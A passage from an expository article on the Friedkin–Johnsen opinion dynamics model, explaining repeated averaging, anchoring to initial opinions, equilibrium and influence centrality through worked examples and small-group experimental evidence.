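# Attachment to initial opinions and lasting disagreement in the Friedkin–Johnsen model

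## Repeated averaging and the puzzle of lasting disagreement

The Friedkin–Johnsen model describes mathematically how people in a group change their opinions by exchanging them. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, both at the University of California at Santa Barbara, published it in 1990 and developed it over the following decades. Each person in the model repeatedly averages the opinions of others while still giving some weight to their own initial opinion, and the usual result is stable disagreement. Older models leave out this attachment to initial opinions, and groups in them nearly always end in complete agreement. The Friedkin–Johnsen model is one response to the mismatch between that result and real groups, which often continue to disagree.

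Whether discussion ends in agreement also matters for thinking about values. Some proposals for what advanced AI should serve, of which coherent extrapolated volition is the best known, appeal to what people would want after learning more and reflecting together for a long time. Such a proposal gives a single target if long reflection tends to bring people to one view. Otherwise, somebody still has to decide whose view counts or how to combine them. Averaging models greatly simplify reflection, since nobody in them offers an argument, but they let us work out exactly which assumptions produce agreement and which prevent it.

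### Opinions as numbers

An opinion in these models is a number on a scale, and that number can represent many things. Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Social Influence*, use driving as an example. The number might be a view about the proper speed on a highway, a belief about how fast cars actually go there, an attitude (how good or bad it is to drive at a given speed), or the speed at which a person drives. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, describe a scale from −1 to +1, which suits degrees of support for a policy. The number can also represent a value judgment. Friedkin, in *Social Influence Network Theory*, studied people involved in running American school districts who disagreed about whether it was fairer to fund every school in proportion to its number of students or to give more to schools with low academic results. Positive numbers stood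 for proportional funding and negative numbers for giving more to the schools with low results.

A list of numbers can represent an opinion that a single number cannot. For example, a person might divide 100 points among competing priorities or assign probabilities to several outcomes. The average of two such lists has the same total, so the same mathematics applies to each entry.

Shifting the zero point of an opinion scale or changing its units makes no real difference to the result of averaging, but a nonlinear change of scale does. If one person favours a speed limit of 60 km/h and another favours 120 km/h, they meet at 90 km/h when they average speeds, but at 80 km/h when they average the time it takes to cover a kilometre (one minute and half a minute). Writing a value judgment as a number therefore assumes that "halfway between" two positions has a definite meaning. That assumption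 is easy to accept for a speed limit or a budget share, but it needs an argument for a view on whether animals have rights.

### Influence weights and the averaging rule

Suppose each person in a group of n divides one unit of attention among the group's members, including themselves. The share person i gives to person j's current opinion is the influence weight wᵢⱼ, and W is the table of all these weights. A person's self-weight is the share they give to their own current opinion. Attention need not be mutual, so a student may give a teacher a weight of 0.6 and receive a weight of 0 in return.

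In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with the weighted average of the opinions they attend to:

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Everyone updates at once, and the weights stay the same from round to round. If u is the list of initial opinions, the opinions after t rounds are Wᵗu, where the table of weights W is applied t times.

The social psychologist John French proposed this rule in 1956 as a way to measure social power, meaning a person's ability to move the group's eventual opinion. In his version, people give equal weight to every opinion they can see, including their own. *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) describes how the mathematician Frank Harary let the self-weight differ from the weight given to others in 1959. Harary also proved conditions for agreement that French had only stated. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot allowed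 any weights. He wanted a way for a panel of experts with different probability distributions over the outcomes of an experiment to reach a common one. The procedure requires no chairman, and no expert has to know what the whole panel thinks. The general form of the rule is usually called the DeGroot model.

Averaging one's opinion with other people's can be sensible for one round. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, point out that if each person starts with an independent estimate of some fact, with normally distributed noise, then the Bayesian estimate is a weighted average that gives more weight to the people one takes to be more precise. This justification fails when the averaging is repeated, because by the second round my neighbour's opinion already contains mine and those of people I have heard from directly, so I count the same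 evidence several times. Golub and Jackson call the process naïve for that reason, but they also defend it as a manageable substitute for calculations that nobody in a large network could carry out.

### Three people reach agreement

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) illustrates French's version with three people in a line, here called Ann, Ben and Cara. Ann and Cara each hear only Ben, while Ben hears both. Under French's equal weights, Ann and Cara each give 1/2 to themselves and 1/2 to Ben, and Ben gives 1/3 to each of the three. Suppose they are discussing the speed limit for a road, and Ann starts at 60 km/h, Ben at 120 and Cara at 110.

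| Round | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0 | 120.0 | 110.0 |
| 1 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 115.0 |
| 2 | 93.3 | 100.6 | 105.8 |
| 3 | 96.9 | 99.9 | 103.2 |
| 4 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 101.6 |
| 5 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.8 |

The gap between Ann and Cara halves every round, and all three opinions approach 100. The simple average of the starting opinions is about 96.7, so Ben's high starting opinion counts for more than a third of the weight. His exact share can be found without running the rounds. Twice Ann's opinion plus three times Ben's plus twice Cara's is 120 + 360 + 220 = 700 at the start. After a round of averaging, twice Ann's new opinion equals the sum of Ann's and Ben's previous opinions, three times Ben's equals the sum of all three, and twice Cara's equals the sum of Ben's and Cara's. These add up to the same weighted sum as before, so it stays at 700 in every round. Once all three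 hold the same opinion, seven times that opinion must equal 700, so the opinion is 100, and Ben's starting opinion has a weight of three sevenths.

The consensus is thus a weighted average of the initial opinions, with weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. These weights are French's measure of social power. Ben has more power than the other two because both of them listen to him. In larger groups, too, a person's weight in the consensus is high if the people who listen to that person have high weights.

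The consensus need not be correct. Golub and Jackson found that a large group of averagers, each starting with an independent noisy estimate, ends near the truth only if the weight of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the group grows. A few people whom everyone listens to are enough to prevent this, because their individual errors never average out. On a question of value, it may be unclear what would count as an error, but the arithmetic is the same, and the final view still depends heavily on the initial opinions of the most influential members.

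### When averaging ends in consensus

The case of Ann, Ben and Cara is typical. A DeGroot group reaches consensus from any starting point if everyone influences everyone else, directly or through intermediaries, and the pattern of listening does not make opinions cycle. Golub and Jackson explain that, as long as people differ, someone with the lowest opinion must be listening to someone with a higher one, and someone with the highest opinion to someone with a lower one. Averaging pulls both extremes inwards and can never push them outwards, because an average always lies between the values averaged, so the gap between the extremes shrinks to zero.

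The condition about cycles excludes a rather artificial case, in which two people each ignore their own opinion and adopt the other's, so they swap views for ever. In Golub and Jackson's three-person version, convergence depends on whom the third person copies. The first person splits attention equally between the second and the third, the second copies the first, and the third copies the second. Their opinions converge even though nobody has any self-weight, and the consensus gives their initial opinions weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. If the third person copies the first instead, opinions can swing back and forth without end. In a group where everyone influences everyone else, a positive self-weight for even one member prevents this.

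Proskurnikov and Tempo show that if every self-weight is positive, the group reaches consensus exactly when at least one person influences all the others, directly or through a chain, so universal mutual influence is not necessary. If one person listens to nobody else and everybody else listens to that person, directly or indirectly, the group ends at that person's opinion. If two people with different opinions each listen to nobody else, consensus is impossible. Anyone who gives those two equal weight and the remaining weight to their own current opinion ends halfway between them.

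Unless people ignore each other this completely, the size of the weights affects only where the group ends up and how long it takes to get there, not whether it reaches agreement. If two people each give 99 per cent of the weight to their own current opinion and 1 per cent to the other's, the gap between them still shrinks by 2 per cent a round. It halves in about 34 rounds, and they eventually converge on the midpoint of their starting views. A high self-weight only slows agreement, because people are holding on to their current opinion, which has already moved from where it started.

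### Abelson's puzzle

The psychologist Robert Abelson encountered this result in 1964 and found it troubling. In Abelson's model, opinions changed continuously instead of in separate rounds, each moving towards the others at a rate set by the amount of contact. Groups eventually agreed unless some part of the network was cut off from the rest. Abelson then let the strength of the pull depend on the two opinions involved, so that distant views might attract each other only weakly. Agreement still followed, as long as the pull varied smoothly and never vanished. (Abelson left out the smoothness requirement, which Proskurnikov and Tempo supply.) But field studies of communities described towns split into two camps, with opinions clustered at both ends of the scale. If nearly every plausible model ends in unanimity, Abelson wrote, one has to ask "what on earth one must assume" to obtain such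 a division.

Flache and colleagues cite evidence from discussion experiments, college dormitories, international work teams and opinion surveys that real groups stay divided. Friedkin's school districts are a good example, because the people in them talked to, advised and befriended one another. Of 267 people surveyed in five policy groups, roughly half favoured the flat rule and half the compensatory one, and support for the flat rule was between 46 and 67 per cent in every group.

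A defender of plain averaging can reply that agreement is more common than it looks. As Flache and colleagues remark, people overlook the many questions on which a group agrees, because nobody argues about them any more. The defender can also reply that a divided group may not have finished averaging. The two obstinate people above would still be far apart after a dozen conversations, and a survey taken on one date, like the one in the school districts, cannot distinguish a settled disagreement from one that is slowly closing. But slowness does not easily explain divisions that last for generations. It also cannot explain the experiments, also reviewed by Flache and colleagues, in which people grew further apart as they influenced one another, because averaging never widens the distance between a group's extremes.

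For sociologists, the objection was theoretical as well as empirical. Friedkin (2015), in *The Problem of Social Control and Coordination of Complex Systems in Sociology*, traces it to Émile Durkheim's view that lasting disagreement is a normal feature of societies. A theory that permits lasting disagreement only where lines of influence are missing is of little use to a discipline that studies conflict among people who live and work together.

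Most later attempts at an answer let the network change as opinions change. In "bounded confidence" models, for example, people stop listening to anyone whose opinion is too far from their own, so the group breaks into clusters that no longer affect one another. Friedkin argued that disagreement can last without a changing network. Simple averaging with fixed weights can sustain it, even the two-camp kind that Abelson had in mind, provided that something besides the weights stays constant.

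### Taylor's fixed sources

Michael Taylor had supplied such a fixed element in 1968. Taylor kept Abelson's drifting opinions and added sources of communication, such as newspapers or broadcasters, whose positions never change. Other people influence each person's opinion, and one or more sources also influence it to a degree that varies from person to person.

Suppose Ann and Ben each respond equally strongly to the other and to a favourite newspaper. Ann's paper campaigns for a speed limit of 60 km/h and Ben's for 120. Ann's opinion settles halfway between her paper's position and Ben's opinion, and Ben's settles halfway between his paper's position and Ann's opinion. The only pair of opinions that satisfies both conditions is 80 for Ann and 100 for Ben. These opinions are much closer together than the papers' positions, but they get no closer, even though Ann and Ben never stop influencing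 each other.

In groups of any size, opinions likewise settle at a single equilibrium if at least one source reaches each person, directly or through others. Each final opinion is a weighted average of the sources' positions, so the group ends in agreement if the sources agree and usually remains divided if they differ. People's initial opinions do not affect the result. Ann and Ben would still have finished 20 km/h apart if they had both started at 90.

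Taylor's model explains lasting disagreement by the influence of outside sources, such as media, whose positions stay fixed whatever the group thinks. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that a person who attends to several such sources behaves exactly like a person with a single private source, located at the weighted average of their positions. That private source could also be internal, such as a conviction formed by earlier experience. Friedkin and Johnsen returned to separate rounds of averaging and used each person's own initial opinion as the private source.

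## The Friedkin–Johnsen rule and where it settles

In each round of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people average current opinions just as they do in the DeGroot model, and then mix the result with the opinion they started with. For person i, the rule is

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ(wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)) + (1 − λᵢ)uᵢ

The long bracket contains the weighted average of the opinions, after t rounds, that i attends to, and uᵢ is i's initial opinion. The susceptibility λᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of i's next opinion that comes from this average. The remaining share, 1 − λᵢ, is the anchor weight on the initial opinion. Someone with a susceptibility of 1 has no anchor and behaves like a member of a DeGroot group, while someone with a susceptibility of 0 always keeps their initial opinion.

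For the whole group at once, the rule is

x(t+1) = ΛWx(t) + (I − Λ)u

x(t) lists everybody's opinions after t rounds, u lists their initial opinions, and W is the table of influence weights. Λ is a table with the susceptibilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying a list by Λ scales each person's entry by their susceptibility. The identity table I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying a list by I leaves it unchanged. The process starts from x(0) = u, and the initial opinions also act as anchors in every round.

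Ann, Ben and Cara would agree on a speed limit of 100 km/h under plain averaging, but they would not agree if each had a susceptibility of 1/2.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0 | 120.0 | 110.0 |
| 1 | 75.0 | 108.3 | 112.5 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 109.3 | 110.2 |
| 3 | 76.3 | 109.2 | 109.9 |
| 4 | 76.4 | 109.2 | 109.8 |
| Equilibrium | 76.4 | 109.2 | 109.7 |

At equilibrium, another round changes no one's opinion. Ann averages her own 76.4 with Ben's 109.2 and gets 92.8. She then averages that with her initial 60 and gets 76.4 again.

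### Circumstances, memory and self-confidence

In the 1990 paper, the anchor stood for the circumstances that shape a person's opinion before any discussion, a broader idea than loyalty to an earlier opinion. *Social positions in influence networks* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1997) gave examples such as a person's age, socioeconomic status, or role as a father or physician. These circumstances continue to influence the person during the discussion. For example, if a new funding rule would take money from a head teacher's school, that expected loss still affects the head teacher's opinion at the tenth meeting.

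By 2015 Friedkin was also describing the people in the model as having memories and taking their initial opinions into account. The arithmetic is the same under both interpretations as long as circumstances stay fixed. But if the head teacher moves to a school that would gain from the rule, an anchor based on circumstances changes, while one based on a remembered opinion does not.

The 1990 version had one weight for social influence, the same for everyone, and another for circumstances. In its most general form, these two weights did not have to add up to 1, so opinions could move outside their initial range. Suppose two people both start at 1, and in each round each adds half of the other's opinion to the whole of their own initial opinion. Although they agree from the start, their opinions rise to 1.5, then 1.75, and approach 2. Friedkin and Johnsen therefore imposed what they called a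 balance of forces, so that more weight on other people means less on one's own circumstances. In 1997 they described results outside the initial range as "grossly inconsistent with experimental evidence".

In later versions, each person has a separate susceptibility. Friedkin set it equal to the total weight the person gives to others, so λᵢ = 1 − wᵢᵢ. As Proskurnikov and Tempo explain, the idea is that people's self-confidence also determines how firmly they hold their initial opinion. A person with a self-weight of 0.22 has a susceptibility of 0.78. The rule applies this susceptibility to an average that already includes the self-weight, so the person's next opinion is 22 per cent initial opinion, 17 per cent own current opinion and 61 per cent other people's opinions.

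This link between self-weight and susceptibility reduces the number of quantities a researcher has to measure, but it excludes a familiar kind of person, one who changes their mind slowly but has no attachment to their initial opinion. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (Parsegov, Proskurnikov and colleagues, including Friedkin, 2015) treats the link as a special case and otherwise lets susceptibilities and influence weights vary independently.

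Notation still varies. *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks* (2025) uses a for susceptibility. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) uses θ for the anchor weight, so a person with θ = 1 never moves, whereas a person with λ = 1 has no anchor.

### Two people who listen only to each other

The smallest interesting group has two members. Let A start at 0 and B at 1, let each listen only to the other, and let both have the same susceptibility λ. If a and b are their opinions at equilibrium, then

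a = λb

b = λa + (1 − λ)

Putting the first equation into the second gives b = λ²b + (1 − λ), so b = (1 − λ)/(1 − λ²) = 1/(1 + λ), and a = λ/(1 + λ). The gap between them is

b − a = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0.5, A ends at 1/3 and B at 2/3, which leaves a third of the initial gap between them. The final gap is about 0.82 for λ = 0.1 and about 0.05 for λ = 0.9, and some gap remains as long as the anchor weight is above zero.

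A and B can agree on the way to this equilibrium and still end up disagreeing. With λ = 0.5, both hold the opinion 0.5 after the first round. In the next round, A averages 0.5 with its initial opinion of 0 and B averages 0.5 with its initial opinion of 1, so they move apart to 0.25 and 0.75. The gap between them then alternates between smaller and larger than its equilibrium value, and its distance from that value halves each round.

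If the two susceptibilities differ, the same algebra gives a gap of (1 − λ_A)(1 − λ_B)/(1 − λ_Aλ_B). If A has no anchor (λ_A = 1) but B does, the gap is zero and both end at 1, B's initial opinion. This happens because A only copies B, while B keeps giving weight to B's own initial opinion. Even if B's anchor weight were as low as 1 per cent, A's initial opinion would have no effect on the final opinions, though its influence would take much longer to disappear. If neither has an anchor, they swap opinions at every step and never settle.

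### The equilibrium of any group

The calculation for a larger group follows the same steps. At equilibrium, x(t+1) and x(t) are the same list x, so

x = ΛWx + (I − Λ)u

Moving the terms with x to one side gives (I − ΛW)x = (I − Λ)u. If the table I − ΛW has an inverse, then

x = Vu, where V = (I − ΛW)⁻¹(I − Λ)

V is the total influence matrix. Its entry vᵢⱼ is the weight of person j's initial opinion in person i's equilibrium opinion. For Ann, Ben and Cara it looks like this:

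| | Weight of Ann's initial opinion | Weight of Ben's | Weight of Cara's |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Ann's equilibrium opinion | 28/39 | 9/39 | 2/39 |
| In Ben's | 6/39 | 27/39 | 6/39 |
| In Cara's | 2/39 | 9/39 | 28/39 |

Ann never hears Cara, but Cara's initial opinion still makes up about 5 per cent of Ann's final opinion because it reaches her through Ben. W records only who listens to whom, while V also includes all indirect influence.

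These weights can be found without inverting the table, by using a random walk to trace an opinion back to its sources. Suppose the walk starts at Ann. With probability 1/2, her anchor weight, it stops there. Otherwise it moves to one of the people she listens to (herself included), chosen with probabilities equal to her influence weights, and the same rule applies there with that person's anchor weight and influence weights. The probability that a walk starting at i stops at j is vᵢⱼ. *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds on such walks to estimate equilibrium opinions in large online networks, where inverting the table would take too long. In the two-person case with λ = 0.5, a walk from A stops at A immediately with probability 1/2, after a visit to B and back with probability 1/8, after two such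 visits with probability 1/32, and so on. The total is 2/3, so A's equilibrium opinion is two thirds A's initial opinion and one third B's.

### Why nobody leaves the initial range

Each row of V sums to 1 because the walk is certain to stop, and it must stop at somebody. To show this algebraically, let **1** be the list in which every entry is 1. Each row of W sums to 1, so W**1** = **1**, and therefore (I − ΛW)**1** = (I − Λ)**1**. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of I − ΛW gives **1** = V**1**. People who all start with the same opinion therefore keep it.

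The entries of V are probabilities, so none is negative. Every equilibrium opinion is therefore a weighted average of initial opinions and lies between the lowest and the highest. Opinions also stay in this range before they reach equilibrium, since each new opinion is an average of current and initial ones. When an opinion has several components, such as the shares of a budget, the equilibrium lies in the convex hull of the initial opinions, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all.

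Friedkin reports that in experiments with small groups, opinions after discussion usually stay within the group's initial range. This bound is a serious restriction when a discussion is supposed to find the right answer. If the best speed limit is 50 km/h and nobody starts below 60, this kind of discussion cannot bring anyone to 50. Friedkin therefore regards some initial diversity as crucial for examining an issue properly.

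The bound applies to the group as a whole, but two members can end further apart than they began. Friedkin and Johnsen construct an example with eight people in two cliques. Opinions start at 0, 25, 45 and 50 in one clique and at 50, 55, 75 and 100 in the other. In each clique, the person with the most extreme opinion is a leader to whom the others listen most. The two people who start at 50 are the only link between the cliques. Each gives the other a weight of 0.15 but listens mostly to their own clique, so they move apart. The final gap between them grows with the group's common susceptibility, from about 12 points at 0.25 to about 24 at 0.5 and about 35 at 0.75. At a susceptibility of 1, the gap would disappear and all eight people would agree on 50.

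### When the starting point of the discussion stops mattering

Suppose a persuasive speech changes everyone's current opinions but not their anchors. If everybody has an anchor, the speech has no lasting effect. To see why, compare the discussion after the speech with the same discussion had there been no speech. The anchors are identical in both, so they cancel when we subtract one set of opinions from the other. Each person's new difference is therefore an average of the previous round's differences, multiplied by that person's susceptibility. If nobody's susceptibility exceeds 0.9, the largest difference shrinks by at least 10 per cent in every round, so both discussions approach the same equilibrium.

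This happens if each person either has an anchor or hears, directly or through others, from somebody who has one. Parsegov and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary. They call the people who fail it "oblivious". Oblivious people listen only to one another, so they form a separate DeGroot group inside the larger one. Any final opinions they reach depend on the ones they started with, and they may never settle if they merely copy one another in a circle. In a group where everyone influences everyone else, at least indirectly, a single person with an anchor satisfies the condition, so a walk that traces opinions back to their sources will always reach a place where it can stop.

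Real conversations do not happen in simultaneous rounds, as Friedkin and Johnsen acknowledged. In *Gossips and Prejudices*, Frasca, Ravazzi and colleagues (2013) studied a version in which one randomly chosen person at a time hears one other person, then mixes that opinion with their own current and initial opinions. Opinions keep fluctuating because each conversation pulls someone towards the person they just heard, but each person's average opinion over time converges. If the weights in the two versions correspond in the right way, it converges to the equilibrium of the simultaneous version. The equilibrium therefore depends less on the artificial timetable than the path towards it does, including the moment when A and B exactly agree.

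### Consensus and two camps

A group can reach an equilibrium without agreeing. Friedkin gives a simple argument for when the equilibrium is a consensus. If everyone ends at the same opinion, every average they hear equals that opinion, so anyone with an anchor can stay there only if it was also their initial opinion. Two people with anchors and different initial opinions therefore rule out consensus. A group can reach consensus from every possible starting point only if at most one member has an anchor, and if one does, the consensus is that member's initial opinion.

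Abelson's puzzle was about opinions clustering in two camps, a more specific outcome than disagreement. Friedkin showed that the model can produce this too, first by choosing the final opinions and solving for the initial ones. Suppose six people give equal weight to all six current opinions, and we want three of them to end at −10 and three at 10. The average they hear at equilibrium is 0, so each person's final opinion is their initial opinion multiplied by their anchor weight. Someone with an anchor weight of 0.42 who ends at −10 must have started at about −23.8, and someone with a weight of 0.17 who ends at 10 must have started at about 58.8. Other anchor weights would require other starting points, so an observer who sees only the two camps cannot tell how they came about.

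Two camps can also form when initial opinions have a single peak. Friedkin simulated 1,000 people whose initial opinions followed a bell curve and who each listened to about a fifth of the group, chosen at random. People near the group's average were firmly attached to their initial opinions, and people far from it were open to influence. At equilibrium, the distribution of opinions had two peaks. To see why, suppose that everyone hears roughly the group average of 0. A moderate who starts at 0.5 with a susceptibility of 0.25 ends at about 0.375, and so does someone who starts at 2.5 with a susceptibility of 0.85. Extreme people on each side join the moderates, who have hardly moved, so opinions pile up on either side of the centre.

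When Friedkin instead made the people at the extremes firm, no such camps formed. The explanation therefore depends on who is firm as well as on there being anchors, and Friedkin acknowledges that psychologists have not established which pattern is typical.

### Four people on the telephone

A network of four people from experiments that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1999 has become a standard illustration of the model. According to Frasca and colleagues, participants formed an opinion on an issue, on a scale such as 1 to 100, and then discussed it by telephone with other members the organisers had chosen. After several rounds, they gave their final opinions and estimated how much each of the others had influenced them.

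Proskurnikov and Tempo use this group's influence weights, give its members the initial opinions −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1, and set each member's susceptibility to 1 minus their self-weight. The last column below lists the equilibrium opinions.

| Person | Weight given to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | Susceptibility | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.120 | 0.360 | 0.300 | 0.780 | −1.0 | 0.17 |
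| 2 | 0.147 | 0.215 | 0.344 | 0.294 | 0.785 | −0.2 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.178 | 0.446 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

Person 3 listens to nobody and stays at 0.6. The other three move towards this opinion without reaching it, and the gap between the highest and lowest opinions falls from 2 to about 0.5. Person 1's opinion changes the most. It ends as a weighted average of the initial opinions, with 55 per cent of the weight on person 3's, 28 per cent on person 1's own, and most of the rest on person 4's.

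Proskurnikov and Tempo also change the susceptibilities while keeping the influence weights. If nobody has an anchor, everyone ends at 0.6, because person 3 still gives no weight to anyone else and the others all listen to person 3. If persons 2 and 3 never change their opinions and persons 1 and 4 have no anchors, persons 1 and 4 end close together, at about 0.39 and 0.37, between the two fixed opinions. W is the same in all three cases, so W alone does not determine whether the group agrees.

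In the experiment, the four people started at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and ended at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The total influence matrix reproduces these final opinions almost exactly, but the match is no evidence for the model, because Friedkin and Johnsen used the final opinions to estimate the weights.

### Self-weight, anchors and refusal to move

Words such as "stubborn" can mean several things that have different effects in the model. The rows below show them separately for the two-person group. In each row, A starts with opinion 0 and B with opinion 1, and neither has any self-weight unless the row mentions it.

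| What holds A and B back | A ends at | B ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Self-weight of 0.9 for both, no anchors | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Self-weight of 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, no anchors | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Anchor weight of 0.5 for both | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Anchor weight of 0.5 and self-weight of 0.9 for both | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| A refuses to move, B has no anchor | 0 | 0 |
| A refuses to move, B has an anchor weight of 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
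| Anchor weight of 0.5 for both, with anchors at 0 and 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Self-weight on its own only delays consensus, unless a person gives all their weight to their own opinion. If one person has more self-weight than the other, the consensus also moves towards that person's initial opinion.

Once people have anchors, self-weight also affects how far apart they end. Friedkin and Johnsen's 1997 formula for the remaining gap implies that raising both self-weights from 0 to 0.9 widens it from 1/3 to 5/6 when the anchor weight is 0.5. Each person gives less weight to the other in each round, so the other pulls them less far from their anchor. At equilibrium, someone with a self-weight of 0.9 and a susceptibility of 0.5 behaves exactly like someone with no self-weight and a susceptibility of 1/11. A researcher therefore cannot tell from final opinions alone how much of a person's firmness comes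 from self-weight and how much from the anchor.

A partially anchored person can still change their opinion a lot. Person 1 in the telephone group has an anchor and still moves across more than half of the group's initial range. Self-weight can have the same effect as an anchor only in the extreme case where a person never moves. If a person's self-weight is 1, their current opinion always equals their initial opinion, so the rule gives the same result whichever of the two it uses.

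The literature uses "stubborn" in two senses. Parsegov and colleagues apply it to anyone with an anchor, meaning a susceptibility below 1, and call people with a susceptibility of 0, who never move, "totally stubborn". Proskurnikov and Tempo reserve "stubborn" for people who never move and call everyone with an anchor "prejudiced". The meaning of a theorem about a group with one stubborn member therefore depends on which definition it uses.

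In the last row of the table, the anchors differ from people's starting opinions. Proskurnikov and Tempo allow for this, for instance where the anchor comes from the media. Shirzadi and colleagues give each person a fixed private opinion and a public one that changes, and someone might well open a negotiation with an opinion other than their private one. If everyone has an anchor, the equilibrium depends only on the anchors. A person's final opinion can then lie outside the range of the starting opinions, as B's does here, but never outside the range of the anchors.

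### Influence centrality and PageRank

French's measure of social power requires a consensus, which a group with anchors usually does not reach, so Friedkin replaced it with an average. A person's influence centrality is the average of their column of V, which is the average weight of their initial opinion in everyone's equilibrium opinion, including their own. The centralities sum to 1 and are also the weights of the initial opinions in the group's average final opinion.

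In the telephone group, person 3 has an influence centrality of 0.66, person 4 has 0.16, and persons 1 and 2 have about 0.09 each. In the other group, Ben has 5/13, and Ann and Cara have 4/13 each. Ben is still the most influential, but his lead is smaller than under plain averaging, where he had 3/7 and the others had 2/7 each. Anchors spread influence more evenly here because all three people give half the weight in each new opinion to their own initial view.

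A few people can still have great influence over a large group. In one of the school policy groups, 61 per cent of members favoured the flat funding rule. Friedkin simulated the same group with one central-office administrator, who had favoured the rule, starting out indifferent, and support fell to 21 per cent. With the administrator starting out opposed, it fell to 6 per cent. Friedkin had used the model to infer the initial preferences from the final ones, so these numbers measure how sensitive the model is to one person, and nobody observed such a swing.

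PageRank, the measure Google originally used to rank web pages, is a special case of influence centrality. A page's rank is the long-run share of time spent there by a surfer who follows a random link from the current page with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps to a page chosen at random from the whole web. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that this share equals the page's influence centrality in a group where pages replace people, links replace influence weights, and every page has a susceptibility of 0.85. As the common susceptibility approaches 0, all the centralities approach the same value. As it approaches 1, they approach French's social power, provided plain averaging would produce a consensus.

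Much of the computer science literature uses a simpler rule under the same name. Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2022) call it the restricted Friedkin–Johnsen model in *Dynamics of opinion polarization*. Each person takes a weighted average of their initial opinion, which has a weight of 1, and their neighbours' current opinions, which are weighted by the strength of each relationship. If every relationship has a weight of 1, a person with one neighbour has an anchor weight of 1/2 and a person with nine neighbours has one of 1/10. Under this rule, a person therefore cannot be both well connected and firmly attached to their initial opinion.

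Sun and colleagues use this version and note that, when influence is mutual, the columns of V sum to 1 as well as the rows. Everyone then has the same influence centrality, and the group's average opinion at equilibrium equals its initial average. A well-connected person reaches more people but also gives less weight to their own initial opinion, and the two effects cancel exactly. Neither result holds for the general rule, under which person 3 in the telephone group helps raise the average from 0.10 to 0.45. Biondi and colleagues complain that papers often call both rules "the Friedkin–Johnsen model", which makes it hard to know which rule a finding applies to.

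## How well the model describes people and language models

The main evidence for the Friedkin–Johnsen model comes from laboratory discussions in small groups. *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) reports an experiment with 120 undergraduates in 30 groups of four. Each group discussed 15 choice dilemmas in random order. A choice dilemma is a choice between a risky option with a high payoff and a safer one with a low payoff, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a firm that may fail. Participants state how confident of success they would have to be, from 0 to 100 per cent, before taking the risk.

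Participants wrote down an answer privately, talked until their opinions had settled (a median of 11 minutes), and gave a final answer. Each person then divided 100 units among the four members, including themselves, to show how much each had influenced their view. Someone who kept 60 units has a self-weight and an anchor weight of 0.6, because Friedkin and colleagues tie susceptibility to self-weight.

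These reports give the whole table of influence weights, from which Friedkin and colleagues calculated the total influence matrix and then each person's expected final opinion. They adjusted nothing to improve the fit. Over 1,800 final opinions, the correlation between prediction and observation was 0.87. For the change from initial to final opinion it was 0.81, so the predictions account for about two thirds of the variation in these changes. Predicting changes is the harder test, because initial opinions alone give some idea of where people will end up.

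However, neither figure measures how well the model predicts opinions in advance, because participants reported the weights after the discussion, when they knew who had moved and towards whom. A person who has just adopted Ben's number will probably credit Ben with a lot of influence. The experiment shows that, under the model's rule, people's accounts of who influenced them fit their changes of opinion. Weights collected before the discussion would be stronger evidence if they fit equally well.

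### More agreement than the weights allow

Two results in the same data count against the model. In one, Friedkin and colleagues used a regression to predict final opinions from both the model's prediction and the initial opinion. The initial opinion should have added nothing if the model weighted it correctly, but its coefficient was −0.28. Among people with the same predicted final opinion, those who had started 10 points higher ended nearly 3 points lower. People therefore moved further from their initial opinions than the model predicted from their reported weights.

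The other is the amount of exact agreement. Of the 450 discussions, 37 per cent ended in disagreement, 32 per cent in consensus on a member's initial opinion, and 31 per cent in consensus on a compromise that no member had held at the start. Because anchors prevent full agreement, the rule allows such a compromise only if all four self-weights are zero. If all four members start with different opinions, consensus on one member's opinion requires the other three to have self-weights of zero.

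The reported weights cannot satisfy these conditions. Self-weights averaged about 0.64 over the last 14 issues. If everyone in the groups that failed to agree had kept all 100 units, and the groups that did agree had exactly the weights the rule requires, the average would have been only about 0.45. A few groups had members who started with the same opinion, which relaxes the conditions, but not enough to account for the difference.

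It is plausible that the rule describes how opinions move closer together and that people then round them off. Four students at 58, 60, 60 and 63 may well all write down 60, particularly if they think the task is to agree. Friedkin and colleagues told some groups to try hard for consensus and put little pressure on others, and report that agreement seemed to be an imperative even under low pressure. If people did round off, something outside the model produced the final agreement in most of these discussions. The experiment would also provide only limited evidence about lasting disagreement, since the model's distinctive prediction failed more often than it held.

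### Self-weight and past influence

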